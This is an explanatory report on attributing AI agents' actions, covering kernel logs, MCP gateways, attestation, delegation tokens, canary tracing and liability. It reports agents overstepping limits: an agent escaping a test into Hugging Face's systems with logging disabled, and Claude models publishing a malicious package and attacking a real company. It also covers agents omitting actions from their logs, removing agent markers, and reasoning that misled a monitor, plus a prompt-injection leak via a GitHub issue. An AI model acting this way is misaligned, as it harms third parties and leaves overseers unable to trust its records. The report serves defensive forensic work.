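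The main study had 4,047 sessions, some with staged attacks. King and colleagues compared how well ten detectors recognised the attacks from kernel events, from application records (the prompt, tool descriptions and transcript), or from both. Each score in the table is the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious session above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Attack | Application records | Kernel events | Both |
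|---|---|---|---|
| A tool secretly copies credentials into a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Retrieved text contains a planted reference | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Text steers the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The stolen credentials don't appear in the transcript because the tool reads them without reporting this to the model. By contrast, a planted reference changes what the agent writes but hardly affects its requests to the kernel.

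In the bucket case, the kernel would record the command line of the cloud provider's program, including the bucket's name, but not what led the agent to run the command.

The perfect result may not carry over to an ordinary laptop. King and colleagues exclude agents that start as plain processes without a wrapper, agents that were already running when recording began, and agents inside code editors or desktop applications. The employee's agent is of the first kind. A company could start it from a launcher that creates the same boundary, using a Linux virtual machine on a Mac. But the log would still miss any work that the agent passes to a background service outside the container. A malicious agent could also try to detach `strace`. The log would contain the attempt, but the study's detectors didn't use this information.

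### Gateways and receipts

A gateway can record tool calls without relying on the harness. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes cMCP, an open-source gateway that can run in a confidential virtual machine. The agent sends its MCP tool calls to the gateway, which checks each one against a written policy, then allows it, blocks it or removes part of it. The hardware attestation includes a measurement of the policy, so an outsider can check which rules were in force. The gateway adds each call to a protected log and signs the result.

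By default, cMCP signs one record per session, but a company can have it sign one per call. This choice became more important in July 2026, when a new version of MCP removed the protocol's session identifier. Any request can now go to any copy of a server, so a single copy may not see the whole session. Each request needs to include the agent's session ID so that the records can be joined later. cMCP is still a developer preview, and its evidence stops at the gateway, so it doesn't cover what the tool server did with a call.

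An MCP gateway wouldn't have recorded the bucket's deletion, because the agent used a shell command. If the company kept the cloud credential at the gateway, nothing on the laptop could delete a bucket without going through it.

The cloud provider receives every request the agent makes to it, however the agent sends it. Its log can include the agent's session, as Steele demonstrated with CloudTrail. But Kovrr notes that AWS records operations on individual stored objects only if the customer switches this on and pays for it. AWS also requires a bucket to be empty before it can be deleted, so the default log might show the bucket's deletion but not which objects the agent removed first.

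A customer who doesn't trust the agent's operator can ask for signed receipts in addition to an ordinary log. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a system in which the service signs a receipt for each request with its own key, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. The owner can find the receipts by looking up the token that the agent used. The operator can't forge or remove them, but the service has to take part, and a receipt can't show which program on the laptop used the token.

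### Matching the records

With records from three of these places, the deletion might look like this:

| Recorder | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 02:14:07 | Session `coding-agent-7f3a` runs a shell command to delete `old-test-data` |
| Kernel | 02:14:07 | The agent's shell starts the cloud command-line program with `old-test-data` in its arguments |
| Cloud provider | 02:14:09 | Deletion of `old-test-data` for the employee, session `coding-agent-7f3a` |

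The three entries name the same bucket, and their times are within two seconds of each other. The session ID links the first entry to the third, and the process ancestry in the second shows that the agent's shell ran the command. If the harness's entry were missing, the other two would reveal the gap. If the kernel had recorded no matching process, the harness might have sent the request directly, or another machine might have sent it with a stolen token.

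Without a session ID in the cloud log, an investigator has to rely on the time and the bucket's name, which may fit two sessions equally well. If several agents share a service account, matching the records produces a set of possible actors rather than one name, as Kovrr acknowledges. The company also needs to keep all the records long enough. If it keeps agent telemetry for six months but cloud logs for 90 days, it can only compare them for 90 days.

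To tie an action to a session, a log needs the action's arguments as well as its type. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that an IETF draft on agent identity requires logs to include the requested action but does not require details such as an email's recipient. An entry for "delete bucket" with no bucket name would match every bucket deletion made around the same time.

### Protecting the record from later changes

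A company can make later edits detectable by chaining the hashes of the actions, as a PCR chains measurements. The table uses the same toy hash as the boot example, and its last column shows the chain if someone leaves out the deletion.

| Action | Hash | Chain value | Without the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the buckets | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Delete `old-test-data` | 58 | 54 | |
| Write a summary | 22 | **87** | **18** |

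If the company sends the final 87 to an outside party, removing the deletion from the log later will produce a visible mismatch. But if the harness never logs the deletion, the chain ends at 18, the outside party receives 18, and every later check succeeds. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system that publishes such values on a blockchain, states that the system doesn't guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

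Zhao shows why no signature can fix this. If the agent deletes a bucket and leaves that out of its log, the log is identical to the one it would have written if it had only listed the buckets and written a summary. Someone who reads only the agent's log therefore can't confirm that it deleted nothing. Signing the log or storing a copy elsewhere doesn't help, because the signature and the copy cover the same entries either way.

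The remedy is a second record that the agent doesn't write. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into a harness's log. The harness's own hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness detected all 28.

Even a second record may not show who took an action. In one of Zhao's examples, an agent's signed log lists three emails, but the mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have sent it from the same account. Zhao would leave the question undecided until another record, such as the gateway's note of which client connected, shows who sent the email.

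### Binding an action to the hardware

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* starts from an "action evidence package", a signed record of the action, the person or policy that authorised it, the inputs and tool calls, and the outcome. To bind the package to the hardware, the machine's software hashes the outcome and combines the hash with the verifier's nonce, and the TPM includes the combined value in its quote.

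The proposal gives each action two verdicts. The first, based on the package, is "authorised", "unauthorised" or "indeterminate". The second, based on the hardware evidence, is "attested", "contested" or "expired". An action that is authorised but contested deserves particular attention, because the agent's record looks fine but the hardware evidence indicates a different machine state from the one the operator claimed.

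A small experiment tested four cases:

| What happened | Result |
|---|---|
| The machine was in its approved state and the nonce was fresh | Attested |
| A different measurement stood in for a swapped model | Contested |
| Someone replayed an old quote | Expired |
| Someone put a false outcome with a valid quote | Rejected |

The experiment used a software imitation of a TPM, an invented action and a stand-in for the model's measurement, so it shows that the protocol works but not that it is secure on real hardware. As with the session record, the TPM will sign a false value, such as malware's report that the bucket still exists. Running the model again may not help, since it may give a different answer to the same input.

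These records will be easier to compare if different agents use the same format. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF in February, proposes a format for whole sessions. It covers prompts, model answers, tool calls and their results, system events, and reasoning where available. Each entry can link to the one before it, and a contributor field shows whether the contributor was human, AI, mixed or unknown. The format also links the session to the files it changed. The draft's first goal is to assure readers that the recorded conversation is the one that took place. A signature over the record can't do this alone, so Birkholz and colleagues also intend the format to work with RATS attestation of the machine.

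### KNOX's record of a whole run

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, go further by putting the agent and the program that records its actions in the same protected hardware. They designed KNOX for regulators who want to test an AI system without seeing its weights. It runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine, with the models on a protected Nvidia H100 graphics processor:

1. A planner model reads the user's request and lists the expected tool calls in order.
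2. An executor model proposes each call.
3. A separate monitor compares the call with the plan and the other rules, then allows or blocks it.
4. The monitor adds the call, the checks and the result to a graph.

KNOX chains the entries, or nodes, in order and includes a sequence number with the hash of each. A second hash, the structure root, covers the shape of the graph, including which agent each branch belongs to. One hardware quote covers both the last chain value and the structure root. If someone removes a node or an agent's entire branch, at least one of those two values will no longer match.

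This adds little running time. With all the checks switched on, the hardware quote took 3.7 to 4.6 milliseconds, building the graph took 16 to 30, and each signature took about 0.1. The total was at most 0.083% of the running time with one agent and 0.419% with several. These figures exclude the overhead of running in protected hardware, which was under 7% in earlier tests. The tools also returned placeholder answers, so the figures don't measure how KNOX would perform with real services.

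The graph contains only what the monitor observes, so it misses actions that a compromised tool takes by calling the kernel directly instead of making a tool call. In a test with 100 cases, the monitor alone stopped 74% of unauthorised actions, and adding kernel restrictions raised this to 100%. But the quote doesn't directly prove that those restrictions were in force. Duddu and colleagues suggest measuring them too in future work.

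If the process crashes or an operator pauses it, the whole run is discarded, including any attestations it had produced. Someone who controls the server could therefore let an agent do damage, then kill the process before it delivers its attestations. Sending each chain value to another machine during the run would reduce this risk.

KNOX would be hard to use with the employee's coding agent, even on suitable hardware. It blocks any call that doesn't exactly match the plan, and a coding agent's next command often depends on the output of the last one. A company could keep the graph and the quote but replace the fixed plan with broader rules.

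### When one agent calls another

An agent can start another agent, called a subagent, to do part of the work. If the subagent runs on the same laptop, it belongs to the same session, but the log needs a separate identifier for it. Some harnesses run subagents inside one process, so the kernel can't tell them apart. In that case, only the harness can record which subagent made each call.

An agent on another company's server has its own session, so the request has to include some reference to the first one. Nested `act` entries are one way to do this. Suppose the employee's coding agent asks a separate clean-up agent to delete the bucket. The clean-up agent's token might include:

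```json
{
  "sub": "employee@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "cleanup-agent-91c2",
    "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-7f3a" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the agent now making the request, and the inner one identifies the agent that called it. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a company gateway that receives such tokens, with one more level for each agent in the chain. The paper calls the result a complete trail, but that is true only if every agent exchanges its token. The clean-up agent's name is missing if the coding agent hands over its own token, and the employee's name is missing if the clean-up agent uses its own service account.

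*HDP* (2026), a proposal for recording how a person's authority passes between agents, also notes that each exchange replaces the old token with a new one, so the service doesn't receive the earlier tokens and has to trust the last server to have copied the names correctly. The exchange also requires an online server. HDP instead adds each step to one growing record that anyone can check offline. *AIP* (2026) reviews another IETF proposal, Transaction Tokens for Agents, which carries the original user's and the agent's identities between services within one trust domain. The proposal has no rule for reducing permissions along the way, so the last service can receive the same authority as the first.

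Tokens show who passed authority to whom, but not what software each agent ran. It might seem that attestation could fill this gap if each agent checked the next. Suppose the coding agent verifies the clean-up agent, which in turn verified a tool server ten minutes earlier. The coding agent still can't safely conclude that the tool server is sound, for several reasons:

- The clean-up agent's company may accept software that the employee's company would reject.
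- The tool server may have changed in those ten minutes.
- The evidence about the tool server doesn't prove that it produced the answer the clean-up agent passed on.
- The clean-up agent may run approved software and still follow an instruction that someone planted in a web page.

Forough and colleagues note that current attestation mostly works between two parties, and that no hardware supports this kind of chain by itself. Whether trust carries over depends on what each party checked and whether anyone authorised the middle party to vouch for the next. They regard a full method, which would also cover freshness, revocation and the limits of delegation, as an open problem. One system, Omega, includes a commitment to an agent's software in its messages to other agents, so each recipient can make its own check. KNOX avoids the problem by running all its agents in one virtual machine under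 one monitor, but this isn't possible when the agents belong to different companies.

### Tracing an agent that presented no record

Sometimes the victim has no session record, token or device key to start from. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of a test and spent about two and a half days in the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Kovrr, the agent carried out around 17,600 actions and joined the internal network with an option that disabled logging. Hugging Face detected the attack but had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic. The two companies found the link only when their separate investigations connected.

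Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a faster way to find the responsible account. Many agents use a model on a provider's servers, and the provider's logs connect each request with an account. An investigator can therefore plant a recognisable signal, or canary, where the agent will read it:

1. An authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts the canary in a web page, file or message.
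2. The agent reads it and sends some of the content to its model.
3. The authorised party gives model providers the canary and a short time window.
4. Each provider searches its own logs for that window and finds the matching session and account.

The canary can be a unique string, such as a made-up reference code. An operator who isn't trying to hide will usually leave it intact. In the tests, exact matching found every code that reached the model's input. A dishonest operator can destroy the string by having another program rewrite everything before it reaches the model.

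For this case, Chocron and colleagues use properties of the content that survive rewriting, such as a caller's mood or a page's purpose. Each property is common, so they secretly choose *k* of them and count a session as a match if the provider's detector finds at least *m* of those *k*. The table gives results for *k* = 5. In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the full list of possible properties but not which five the investigator chose.

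| Type of agent | *m* | Marked sessions found | After general rewriting | After targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Holding conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Attacking test websites | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The error rates are too high to accuse anyone based on a match alone. If 10,000 conversations were active in the time window, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches alongside the one real match. Requiring six of nine properties reduces the rate to 0.20%, or about 20 false matches, but finds only 79.0% of the marked conversations. The method is therefore better for making a shortlist that the provider can compare with other evidence. The results for web pages and attacks may also be too favourable, because the marked inputs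 were longer than the unmarked ones.

An operator who knows the list and the threshold could evade the search by discarding every conversation that contains six of the listed properties. In the stricter setting, this would also discard 84% of ordinary conversations.

The protocol needs a cooperative model provider that keeps logs, so it doesn't work for agents that run their own models. It also depends on reaching the agent while it is active. But Chocron and colleagues count any long, unique text the agent read as a possible canary. The deleted bucket's name might serve if it was distinctive, since the agent probably sent it to the model shortly before 02:14. Searching the provider's logs for the name would lead to a customer account, which might belong to the whole company. To trace the action to the employee's laptop, the company would have to match the provider's session identifier with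 its own session records.

### Recognising an agent by its work

Developers often submit an agent's code under their own names. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) tried to identify the agent from the pull request (called a merge request on GitLab), using 33,580 pull requests from five coding agents and 6,618 labelled as human work. Ghaleb first removed obvious marks such as "Generated with Claude Code", because anyone hiding an agent's involvement can delete them.

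The study reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall with both missed cases and false alarms. The average across agents, weighted by each agent's number of pull requests, was 0.96. That average mostly reflects Codex, which scored 0.98 and made 65% of the agents' pull requests. GitHub Copilot also scored 0.98, but Claude Code, the rarest of the five agents with 458 pull requests, scored only 0.56. Claude Code's score fell to 0.43 when Ghaleb trained the system on older requests and tested it on newer ones.

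Almost all the useful evidence was in the descriptions and commit messages. For example, Codex writes very short messages, and 97% of Copilot's pull requests begin with a commit called "Initial plan". On a more balanced sample, text alone scored 0.89 and code alone 0.59, and adding the code to the other evidence didn't help. The earlier study *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reported an F1 of 97.2% and listed multi-line commit messages as a signature of Codex. Ghaleb found that such a feature can identify Codex by its absence, because Codex rarely has it, and that automatic credit lines can make another agent's short message look long.

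Telling agents from people was somewhat harder, with a score of 0.89 on a balanced sample. At least 5% of the "human" examples were also mislabelled, since they openly mentioned help from an agent. A match identifies a product that thousands of people may use, so for an individual employee it is a reason to look for a session record, not a substitute for one. Some actions, such as a request to delete a bucket, also contain no prose to compare.

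## Where does attribution stay uncertain?

Even when the session record and the action logs agree, an investigator can still be unsure whether the deletion came from session `coding-agent-7f3a` or from something else on the laptop. If it did come from that session, the investigator can still be unsure whose act it was. Better hardware and logging can reduce the technical doubt about the deletion's source, but they do much less to settle authorship, because every field of the record may already be correct.

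### Was it this session?

Malware running under the employee's account can usually use the same saved credentials and signing helper as the agent. A valid request therefore doesn't show whether the agent or the malware sent it, even if the key is stored in security hardware.

In *Agent Authenticator*, the authenticator signs only for processes it launched. According to the paper, this check is weaker where the system can't reliably establish a process's ancestry, and the design relies on a person's approval for risky actions. A signature that includes this approval is better evidence than one without it, because malware can't forge the approval, although it might trick the person into giving it.

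Attribution is harder to protect from an administrator, who has control over the programs that do the checking and the records they keep. *Agent Authenticator* leaves this adversary out of its threat model and aims only to make interference visible. The authenticator signs a regular heartbeat, so an administrator who stops the authenticator leaves a gap in the heartbeats. Each signed request also includes the latest value of the log's hash chain, which gives every service the authenticator contacts partial evidence of the log's contents.

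But a gap can also mean that the laptop went to sleep or lost its network connection. An investigator who finds a gap from 02:05 to 02:20 knows only that the laptop's evidence is missing for the minutes that matter. An administrator who makes the collector record false information leaves no gap.

The weight of a log also depends on who benefits from it. If the laptop's logs attribute an action to the agent, the employee could have falsified them if they had administrator rights. Logs from the same laptop that attribute the action to the employee are stronger evidence, because the employee could have removed them and had a reason to. They still aren't conclusive, because malware with the same rights could have forged them.

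### What does a missing agent marker show?

Some agent processes don't identify themselves as agents. Steele's demonstration, for example, recognises an agent by an environment variable and attributes any request without that variable to a person. The safety of that assumption depends partly on how many calls come from agents.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a cloud service receives 10,000 calls from a company in a week, and 70% of them come from agents. Of the agents' calls, 98% carry an agent marker, as do 1% of people's calls, by accident.

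| Who made the call | With a marker | Without a marker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent | 6,860 | 140 | 7,000 |
| A person | 30 | 2,970 | 3,000 |
| Total | 6,890 | 3,110 | 10,000 |

The probability that an unmarked call came from an agent is:

```
140 / 3,110 ≈ 4.5%
```

This is good enough for estimating how much the company uses agents, but it is a poor basis for deciding who deleted a bucket at 02:14, partly because the mix of callers is different at night. If 99% of night-time calls come from agents and the marker's error rates stay the same, 10,000 such calls include 198 unmarked ones from agents and 99 from people. An unmarked night-time call then has about a 67% chance of coming from an agent.

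The calculation fails more seriously for programs designed to look like a person, which can remove the marker every time. The 98% describes ordinary agents, whose harness sets the marker and whose tools pass it on. If every agent removed the marker, an unmarked call would have about a 70% chance of coming from an agent, almost exactly what the company would have guessed without looking at markers.

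Perhaps ten of the 7,000 agent calls come from a program that hides. Those ten raise the overall probability only from 4.5% to 4.8%, so the company's statistics would hardly change. But an investigator picks an unmarked call because something bad happened, rather than at random, and the ten hidden calls may be heavily over-represented among the bad ones. Testing the marker on the company's own agents wouldn't reveal this either, since those agents don't hide.

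The 1% figure has the same weakness. On average, a marked call has only a 0.4% chance of coming from a person, but an employee who wants to blame the agent can add the marker on purpose.

### An instruction from a stranger

Even if the deletion certainly came from the session, the agent may have been following someone else's instructions. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this with repositories that the researchers had set up themselves. The user had several private repositories and a public one where strangers could post issues (bug reports or requests). The researchers planted a public issue that contained instructions for an agent.

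The user then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a public pull request. The information included the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. Nobody had altered the agent or its tools. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that the agent could read the private data because it was using the user's account.

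A session record would have had the right OS user, person, laptop, program and configuration. GitHub's log would have recorded the user too, but none of this information points to the stranger who wrote the issue.

A log of the tool calls would show the agent reading the issue, then reading the private repositories, then creating the pull request. With a saved copy of the issue, an investigator could find the account that posted it. The order of events suggests that the issue caused the leak but doesn't prove it, because the agent had also read other text. A stronger test is to repeat the session many times with and without the issue. If the agent leaks the data in 18 of 20 runs with the issue and in none of 20 without it (invented figures), the issue was almost certainly the cause.

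Even this wouldn't make the stranger the only person responsible. The user had connected an account with access to every private repository. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observes that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Invariant Labs suggests a rule that limits a session to one repository, which would have prevented the leak. The record can't settle whether the user, the employer or the maker of the agent should have set such a rule.

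### Malware that used the agent

In the Nx attack, the instructions came from a program on the victim's own machine. Nx, a tool for building software, has about six million installs a week. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, attackers stole the project's publishing token and released malicious versions of its packages on 26 August 2025. These stayed available for four hours. An installation script searched the computer for sensitive data, tried to use AI tools such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded the results to a public GitHub repository. *Agent Authenticator* cites a count of 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines.

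Every field in the record of such an AI session could again be correct. The full process ancestry would lead back to the install script, which would show that the employee didn't type the prompt, but it wouldn't identify who wrote the script.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-10894*, an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, states that the malware posted the stolen credentials under the users' own GitHub accounts. The script did this through GitHub's command-line program. An investigator who saw an agent session and an upload in the same minute might attribute the upload to the agent, although the script could have done it without the agent.

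A session record would have handled the attack's later phase better. Wiz's *s1ngularity* reports that an attacker used the leaked tokens to make over 5,500 private repositories public, affecting more than 400 users and organisations. Logs that identify people only by their tokens would again attribute the actions to the victims. But a token that also required a signature from the victim's device key would not have worked on another machine.

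The project itself had an attribution problem, because the stolen token made the malicious packages look like its own releases. Strumpflohner explains that the packages had no provenance signature, which showed that they hadn't come from the normal build process. The npm registry's tools installed them despite the missing signature.

### A model that changed under the same name

A hosted model could also change without altering the session record. Suppose the employee has run the same clean-up task on forty nights without trouble. The provider then updates model C but keeps its name, and the next night the agent deletes the wrong bucket. The session record still contains "C" and the usual root hash.

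*AI Identity* describes model cards as the closest thing to an identity document for a model. Providers publish these cards to list a model's training data, intended uses and test results, but a card offers no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes.

Whether the model changed is unknown, and it affects how one judges the employee. Forty safe runs are a fairly good reason to trust a task, but a weaker one if the model has since changed. The deletion alone doesn't prove that it did. If the provider doesn't certify which version answered, the company could try the task on both versions, but only if the provider still offers the old one.

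### An approval given out of habit

A person's approval is supposed to establish who authored an action, but people can start approving out of habit if an agent asks too often. Fisher compares this to a known attack on sign-in systems, in which a thief who has someone's password sends login prompts to their phone until they approve one. The comparison is plausible, but Fisher gives no figures for how often people approve an agent's requests without reading them.

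Suppose the employee's phone had displayed the deletion request at 02:13 and the employee had approved it with a fingerprint. The record would prove that they were there and approved that exact request, but not that they had read it.

Some surrounding details would help:

- the exact text on the screen;
- the time between the prompt and the approval;
- how many other requests the employee had received that day.

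If an employee approves a request in 0.8 seconds, and it is their 140th approval of the day, the approval is weak evidence that they made a decision. The evidence is much stronger if they took 40 seconds and opened the bucket's list of files first. Speed alone can mislead, though, because an employee who was expecting the request might recognise it at once.

Reducing the number of prompts should make each approval better evidence. *Agent Authenticator* limits prompts to listed actions for this reason, but says user studies would be needed to show whether people read them. Fisher mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions together in advance. The investigator then has to work out whether the plan covered deleting `old-test-data`, which may be difficult if it said "remove unused storage".

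If the company configured the agent to ask for approval 140 times a day, whoever chose that configuration shares responsibility for a careless click.

### When operator, configuration and model all contribute

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had the transcripts and knew which model had taken each action, although its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed one incident. It was still difficult to explain why the models had acted as they did.

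In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. A misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the internet reachable, although the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The prompts didn't specify which systems were in scope. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used a credential from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target.

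In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" and accepted that the models had mostly believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that conclusion in September because it had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The new assessment found that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly.

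The main evidence came from experiments that restarted the models partway through a transcript, with one thing changed:

| What Anthropic changed | Where | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Added signs that the internet was real | Mythos 5, before it committed to publishing the package | The model mentioned the possibility more often but behaved much as before |
| Stated plainly that the host was on the public internet | Mythos 5 | It never published the package by the original route, though it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs |
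| Added a notice that access was not permitted | Opus 4.7, at the real company's site | The share of runs in which it interacted with the site fell from about 69% to 23% |
| Added an instruction from the operator prohibiting access | Opus 4.7, at the same site | The share fell to 0% |
| Offered a way to end an impossible task without penalty | An internal research model, after its target had shut down | It gave up within four turns in every run |
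| Substituted another model | Mythos 5's transcript, as it committed to the plan | Opus 5 declined to continue in every run, and Mythos 5 in about 23% |

The operator, the configuration and the model each contributed to the incidents. The partner's environment was open when it should have been closed, and Anthropic hadn't checked it well enough. The prompts set no limits. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to do so failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. A different model in the same position would sometimes have stopped.

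These contributions don't add up to 100%. Closing the internet connection would probably have prevented all four incidents, and a clear prohibition might have prevented at least one of them even with the connection open. There is therefore no good way to say what percentage of the blame belongs to the model, even with the experimental results.

The model's behaviour also has causes in its training. Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 on exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but released a version without them, partly because employees found that version more usable. Anthropic now considers removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

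A separate incident suggests that the open connection doesn't explain everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where it took unauthorised actions.

The September assessment also has limits. Restarting a model in the middle of a transcript may carry over earlier bad behaviour, other language models did much of the grading, and Anthropic was judging its own products. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, broad access for a separate investigation.

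A model's written reasoning can mislead someone reviewing its session records. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw each tool result in isolation judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model treated only 1% of the evidence that way in its reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read that reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the messages, tool calls and results. Session logs should include the agent's reasoning, but investigators should first read the actions without it.

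The case also supports recording an agent's actual access separately from its prompt. A configuration record containing only the prompt would have listed these models as having no internet access.

### Who should answer for the action?

One simple policy is to hold a named person responsible for everything an agent does. *Agent Authenticator* comes close to this by requiring a named person to approve every credential and every high-risk action. Chan and colleagues suggest that each agent have at least one person who can answer for it, which they compare to a number plate linking a car to its driver. The case for this policy is strong because an agent has no legal standing and a victim needs someone to contact. A person who knows their name is on record may also supervise the agent more carefully.

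A person can be able to answer for an agent without having caused what it did. In the GitHub demonstration, the user asked a harmless question, and in the Nx attack, the victim only installed a package. If the employee has to accept all the blame in such cases, the company has less reason to fix the permissions it chose, and the provider has less reason to fix the model. Naming a person is useful for establishing whom to contact first, but much less useful for deciding who is at fault.

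Sharing responsibility fits these cases better. Chan and colleagues argue that linking an agent to a person is useful even if that person isn't fully responsible, since the employer and the managers who review the agent's work may also bear some responsibility. An insurer might also take on part of it. The objection is that when everyone is partly responsible, perhaps nobody will act. *AI Identity* found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents, so a company can't assume the law will divide responsibility.

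Organizations can reduce this uncertainty by assigning duties before anything goes wrong. The employee could be responsible for the instructions, the IT department for permissions and approval settings, and the supplier for telling customers about model changes. The session record then provides evidence about each duty. Repairs can also go ahead before anyone agrees on blame. In July, Anthropic listed several contributing factors but approached the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

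Sceptics object that an agent's identity can't be used to determine its intent. *AI Identity* argues that a credential can verify what an agent is but can't guarantee what it will do. Flanagan notes that knowing which software made a request is little help in deciding whether a service should allow it. The Anthropic case gives this view considerable support. Even with full transcripts and tools for examining the model's internal state, the company's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence showed and about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

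The five facts narrow down whose intentions matter and where to look for them, though the sceptics are right that the facts don't contain anyone's intention. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent, and gives the example of an agent that books a trip over its user's budget. The user probably didn't intend the purchase if the instruction included the limit, but if it didn't, the agent may have done what the user asked. An investigator needs the instruction and the permissions as well as the name to tell these cases apart.

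A person's intention and a model's may need different treatment. Courts and employers have long inferred what people meant from their words and actions. For a model, it may be more useful to ask which change would have prevented the action, because experiments can help answer that.

### What evidence would help?

In several of these scenarios, the extra evidence exists only if the company, the service or the model provider decided to keep it beforehand.

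| Scenario | Part of the record that fails | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Another program in the employee's account sends the request | The link between the request and the agent's process | Process events stored off the laptop, and a key that only the collector can use |
| An administrator changes the collector or its logs | Everything the laptop reports about its own software | Log copies sent out as the laptop writes them, and the service's own log |
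| An agent removes its marker | The field that separates agents from people | Process ancestry, or proof that a person was present for that action |
| An agent leaves no session record | All of it | The model provider's logs, searched for a planted canary or other distinctive text |
| A stranger plants an instruction in an issue | No field is wrong, but none covers where the instruction came from | A saved copy of what the model read, with its source, and repeated runs without it |
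| Malware starts the installed agent | The ancestry, if it stops at the agent | The full chain of parent processes, and the source of the prompt |
| A thief uses a stolen token on another machine | The person's name, if the service checks only the token | A signature from the device key with each request |
| A provider changes a model but keeps its name | The model field | A signed statement of the version that answered each request |
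| A person approves a request without reading it | The approval, as evidence of a decision | The text displayed, the time taken and the number of other requests |
| A test environment is open to the internet by mistake | The network setting, if it comes from the prompt | A direct check of what the agent could reach, and a written scope |
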